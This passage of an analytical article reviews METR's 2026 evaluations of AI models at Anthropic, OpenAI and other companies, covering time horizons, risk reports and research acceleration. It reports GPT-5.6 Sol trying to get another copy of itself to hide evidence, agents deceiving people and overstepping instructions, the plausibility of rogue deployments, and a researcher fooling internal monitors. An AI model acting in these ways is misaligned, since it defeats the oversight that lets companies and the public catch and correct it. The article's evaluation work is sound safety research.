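|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. The tasks may also have differed in length, which could explain part of these gaps.

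These success rates are low compared with METR's horizons. Naam calculates that AI could complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% success. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Forecasts that convert the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's scale give horizons of about nine hours and six hours, respectively 33 and 41 times as long.

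Those forecasts are not METR measurements. Naam reads the longest 80% horizon on METR's chart as four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure. Much of the factor of 33 therefore depends on extrapolation, although this comparison may understate the gap because OpenAI's agents in October were newer than Mythos.

METR and OpenAI also probably mean different things by an hour of work. METR measures how long a task takes a capable newcomer, but OpenAI's estimates concern its own research, and a researcher would probably think of how long a colleague takes. If newcomers took five to 18 times as long as colleagues, like the contractors who repaired METR's code, the factor of 33 would shrink to between about two and seven.

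Naam argues that this difference can't explain the whole gap, since the usual estimate is tenfold at most, which would still leave a factor of about three. But that estimate comes from a small number of repairs and may not hold for longer tasks. Someone who works on a project for five weeks learns a lot about it, so an insider's advantage should be smaller.

Stricter standards could account for some of the rest. In follow-up work, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Code can pass its tests and still be too poorly written to use. TechRadar reports that apparently finished work at OpenAI can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct. Kinniment and colleagues also found lower performance on the costlier tasks in their update, so METR's results don't support treating one horizon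 as a measure of all research work.

### Which tasks do researchers hand over?

OpenAI's success rates cover only the tasks its staff gave to agents. The rates overstate what agents could do across all research tasks if researchers keep back work they expect agents to fail at, and they understate progress if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate.

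A change in the mix of tasks can hide an improvement or create an apparent one. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If half the tasks are monitoring, the overall success rate is 52%. If that share falls to a quarter, the rate drops to 38.5%, even though the agents are no worse. According to the same article, by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. When starting another agent is so easy, people may give agents tasks with a lower chance of success.

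Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly than forecast. A rough calculation from OpenAI's published success rates shows how much this depends on the threshold. I assumed that the two groups of tasks were 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoint of each range, and drew METR's type of curve through the two rates.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
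|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to the slow end of METR's interval. The 80% horizon hardly grows. Both October values are extrapolations, and the 80% value is far outside the range of the two groups, so its agreement with Naam's adjusted estimate may be a coincidence. Still, the calculation suggests that agents got much better at long tasks but remained far from reliable enough on short ones.

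The gap between OpenAI's data and METR's scale is also smaller at 50% success. METR's trend would have reached about 35 hours in October, 16 times the value from OpenAI's data. The difference between an outsider's and an insider's working time could explain most or all of that gap.

Ambiguous or impossible tasks would especially lower the 80% horizon. If 10% of the tasks were impossible for any agent to complete, removing them would lengthen October's 50% horizon by about a third and its 80% horizon by more than half. The slow growth may therefore come partly from flawed tasks and partly from unreliable agents. OpenAI could better separate the two causes by running its October agents on a fixed set of the tasks that researchers delegated in March.

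## From incomplete measurements to risk judgements: reports on Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2026

AI companies use capability measurements to argue that their models are safe to release. They usually argue that a model can't do some dangerous thing, such as run AI research by itself, so the risk is low. This argument requires an upper bound on what the model can do.

A failed task can provide an upper bound on a model's capability only if the task is easier than the dangerous activity or a necessary part of it. The failure must also come from a lack of ability, not from a poor harness, a small token budget or a model that held back.

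Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can do a researcher's whole job, and gives it a day-long research task. Suppose also that a model that can do the job would fail this task 5% of the time, and one that can't would fail it 80% of the time. If the model fails, the evaluator's estimate should fall from 10% to 0.7%. With a poor harness, the two failure rates might be 50% and 90%, and a failure would lower the estimate only to about 6%. If the task is so easy that both kinds of model pass it 95% of the time, a pass leaves the estimate at 10%. A solved task suite therefore provides no evidence that a model is safe, and it doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

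Even when a model fails some tasks, readers can question whether it would have solved them in a different harness. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that Claude Opus 4.6 might solve METR's whole suite if METR ran it in Claude Code. The post later acknowledged METR's finding that Claude Code made no significant difference, but METR had tested this with the older Opus 4.5.

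Harder tasks can restore a reassuring upper bound on capability only while models lack the dangerous ability, because an accurate test of a model that has the ability will show that it does.

### Anthropic's staff survey

Anthropic had nearly run out of useful tests by February 2026, when it published a risk report covering Claude Opus 4.6. In the report, Anthropic argued that the model was not close to fully automating research in important fields, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it understands AI research best.

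METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Five of the 16 employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic concluded that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

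In a review published in May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. One significant problem was the set of answers employees could choose from. If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, they would all have chosen "unlikely".

METR also doubted that employees can judge such questions accurately, and was especially sceptical that they could judge how far better tools might improve a model they had hardly used. In an earlier METR experiment, people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average, according to a later METR survey of AI use (METR, 2026). This shows how wrong people can be about AI's effect on their own work, but they erred by overrating AI, so the result doesn't suggest that Anthropic's staff underrated Opus 4.6.

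Two other significant problems concerned the argument itself. AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for example by doing all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed, without explicitly arguing for it, that AI research would become dangerous to automate earlier than research in fields such as biology.

METR considered the follow-up conversations a minor problem and had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five employees. But Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied a higher risk. If others had answered "unlikely" because they had too difficult a threshold in mind, nobody would have found out. The survey's introduction also told employees that Anthropic would use it to help rule out a dangerous level of capability, which may have encouraged reassuring answers.

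METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because Opus 4.6 had been public for months without credible reports that it had automated a whole field of research. This second kind of evidence is fairly strong, since many people would have liked to automate their research with the model. But it becomes available only after release, so it can't help a company decide whether to release a model.

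Anthropic's answers to METR's questions revealed that Anthropic had counted one of the five employees as saying no, although this person had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. METR expected the company to correct this factual error and published two reviews, one of the original report and one that took the expected changes into account.

In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic discussed partial acceleration, which METR had found missing from the argument in February. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said AI made its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

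### The judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR had no reliable score for GPT-5.6 Sol but still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It also concluded that the model was below the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, the highest danger level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

The conclusion follows if existing models could not automate AI research and GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of them. METR therefore didn't need to know whether the model's time horizon was 11 or 30 hours. It only had to rule out a very large jump in ability, which is possible with much less precise evidence.

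That evidence included benchmark scores from OpenAI. Cheating on those benchmarks would probably not have undermined the argument, because cheating usually raises scores. If even inflated scores were close to those of other models, GPT-5.6 Sol was unlikely to be far ahead of them.

Saturation is a bigger concern, because a benchmark can't show that one leading model is much stronger than the others if they all score about 95% on it. OpenAI also chose which scores to share. METR's summary doesn't give the scores or name the benchmarks, so readers can't tell how much these problems matter.

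The other part of the evidence is the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which can't reveal an exceptional release. Claude Mythos Preview, announced two months after Opus 4.6 was released, may have been such a release. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the model's gain on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index into about 2.9 doublings of the time horizon. METR's TH1.1 trend implies 0.5 to 0.7 doublings over two months.

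The conversion gave Mythos a horizon of 87 hours. METR later published an upper limit of 55 hours, so the conversion may well have exaggerated the jump.

After its release, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about level with Anthropic's strongest models on Epoch AI's index, which supports METR's verdict. The benchmark scores and the trend were enough to rule out an enormous lead. They would have been much too weak if existing models had already been close to automating AI research, because even a small lead might have been enough to cross the threshold.

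METR concentrated on what the model could do, because it thinks limited ability is still the main reason current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by escaping human control. It was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had found and reported misbehavior, including the model's attempts to have another copy of itself hide evidence. METR reasoned that a company able to catch this would probably also notice worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR said that a test before release can't show whether later models have learned to avoid detection. Checking for that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

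### What METR learned from four companies' internal models

METR had already begun to supplement its task scores with information from companies. During METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Later that year, METR (2025) announced a plan to assess whole companies at regular intervals instead of one model at a time.

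The first such assessment, the Frontier Risk Report, came out in May 2026 and covered February and March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information about how the companies used them. METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment" inside a company, meaning a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission.

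Agents could cause serious harm in this way only if they had the technical ability, made the attempt, and avoided being stopped. The chance of all three can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. An evaluator can therefore set an upper bound on the risk even when agents pass all its technical tasks, if it has good evidence that they would not try or would be stopped.

In the report, METR found that agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. METR based this finding on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. One challenge was to hack METR's own infrastructure.

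METR also found that agents often deceived people or overstepped their instructions when a task was hard, but it knew of no case outside artificial tests where they took extreme actions to gain long-term power. It concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment.

The upper bound came mainly from the third condition. METR judged that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. Agents were much weaker at stealth and strategy than at engineering. The companies' most capable models also had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitoring system could read it.

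METR could not have established all this with a task suite. It knew that the models depended on written reasoning partly because the companies had told it how the models were built. To test the monitoring, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had planned the attacks in private notes. Monitors able to read those notes, as they can read a model's reasoning, would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

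METR says this access let it state an upper bound on risk without the caveats its earlier work had needed. But the bound was unlikely to hold for long, because METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system.

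### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it published the results on November 5. The main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

Zvi quotes METR's list of the evidence it could use. It included:

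- benchmark scores for internal models
- past gains in the efficiency of training
- the computing power used for training in different areas
- the amount of code that staff and AI agents produced
- spending on AI agents
- about 15 interviews with important staff

Two Anthropic researchers who specialize in measuring this acceleration also met frequently with METR. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

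Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. This range is wider than the confidence interval for the scores because METR also took into account doubts that the statistics leave out. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report some disagreement within METR's team.

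A task suite can show that models are improving faster, but it can't show why. With Anthropic's data, METR could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this figure very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase is due to AI, Anthropic would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution.

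Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the public part of this reasoning. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. The acceleration also began around the time Claude became able to program for hours by itself. But an argument by elimination depends on having considered all the important alternatives, and the timing could be a coincidence.

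Anthropic's staff gave far higher estimates. According to The Indian Express, users of the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

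The two figures could both be right. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the total time falls by about half. Because the other 45% still takes as long as before, even an infinitely fast AI could make the work only about 2.2 times as fast overall.

Outsiders can make similar estimates from public figures, but they need stronger assumptions. Kwa (2026), one of METR's researchers, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code was as good and concise as before, standard economic models implied that AI coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. Inside the company, METR could compare such estimates with the progress of the company's models.

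METR found no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that seemed likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more information, so it was not confident in this conclusion.

### Objections to the estimate

The philosopher Toby Ord argued that Anthropic's test scores fit a smaller acceleration. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which may have produced a single jump in ability. Allowing for this jump, Ord found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

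Suppose, for example, that scores used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 in the latest year. If five of those points came from one unusually large training run, the remaining 14 imply a pace 1.4 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times.

METR's finding that growth in training compute had not sped up doesn't fully answer this objection. Compute can grow in large steps even if its average rate stays the same for years, and the latest period may include one of those steps. Ord's figure is inside METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so the disagreement is about the most likely value.

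The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were only the part of the analysis that Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR says the confidential evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This may be true, but Ord and other outsiders can't check it.

Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with those of other companies. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up, or might have trained its models less specifically for the tests than its competitors had. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data hoping to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it. When METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods and benchmarks, and without certain models, nearly all versions still showed progress at about twice the earlier pace.

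These checks can't show whether progress on less well-defined work has sped up as much, because the index mostly covers tasks with easily verified answers. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. On the other hand, scores may understate progress. Growth in AI's mathematics scores did not speed up much even as AI began to solve famous open problems.

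### Anthropic's response and its own threshold

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

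The size of the acceleration matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring all of its AI development and to have made its models much harder to steal.

In August, Anthropic had said that progress was faster "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR estimated the factor at 1.97 from the company's private data. That estimate is too close to two, and too uncertain, to show which side of the threshold the company was on. In a separate review of the August report, METR found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

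The answer also depends on whether the threshold counts the whole increase in pace or only the part due to AI. If the pace has doubled but only 80% of the increase is due to AI, then AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless read the findings as showing that Anthropic had probably crossed its threshold. Anthropic later said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold, citing the current pace and what it expected from its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications.

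### Who decides what METR can publish?

METR's access came with different conditions each time:

| METR's work in 2026 | The company's rights | What METR reported |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February report | Redact sensitive information or veto publication | No redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report | Approve the release of non-public evidence | Public conclusions, with a private report for each company |
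| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | Review and approve the published summary | No changes that METR considered problematic |
| Assessment inside Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative redacted |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the company would check only for confidential information, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

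During the assessment inside Anthropic, METR could publish its general conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. This protected its conclusions better than an arrangement with a veto, but readers saw less of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted the majority of the most informative evidence, including the analysis of what might slow progress, from a report of about 100 pages.

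In the private report for each company in the Frontier Risk Report, METR could also discuss evidence that it could not publish. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose.

### Is access worth more than a public score?

The main advantage of access is that an evaluator can examine a company's claims about itself. METR found the miscounted survey answer only because Anthropic had shared details of the follow-up conversations. METR's criticism of the August report relied partly on a private version of that report. Better scores on METR's tasks would not have revealed either problem.

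Evaluators' access also includes internal models, which a chart of public models leaves out. Some of the risks arise while companies are using these models before release.

But outsiders can correct a public score more easily than a judgement based on confidential evidence. ErnestScribbler, Nguyen and Fithian could all reanalyse METR's time horizons because METR had published much of the data. In the assessment inside Anthropic, outsiders could reanalyse only the benchmark scores. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine the confidential evidence, which had several plausible interpretations, and other experts might have read it differently. METR said the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

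METR's access also depends on keeping a working relationship with the companies it assesses. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports, 12 of which involved a partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek or Qwen models from China.

There is no sign that METR softened its November findings to please Anthropic, since they contradicted the impression left by the company's August report. But it isn't clear which result would have suited Anthropic better, because faster progress may worry regulators and still appeal to investors, to whom the company was about to offer shares.

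A company can also refuse access altogether. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Without the developer's help, an evaluator can test public models but can't investigate unreleased models or internal research.

A second group of experts could check METR's reasoning without making the evidence public. Zvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to request an outside review of the August risk report but had not used it. After METR's November report, Zvi also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give lawmakers the full version without the company's consent.
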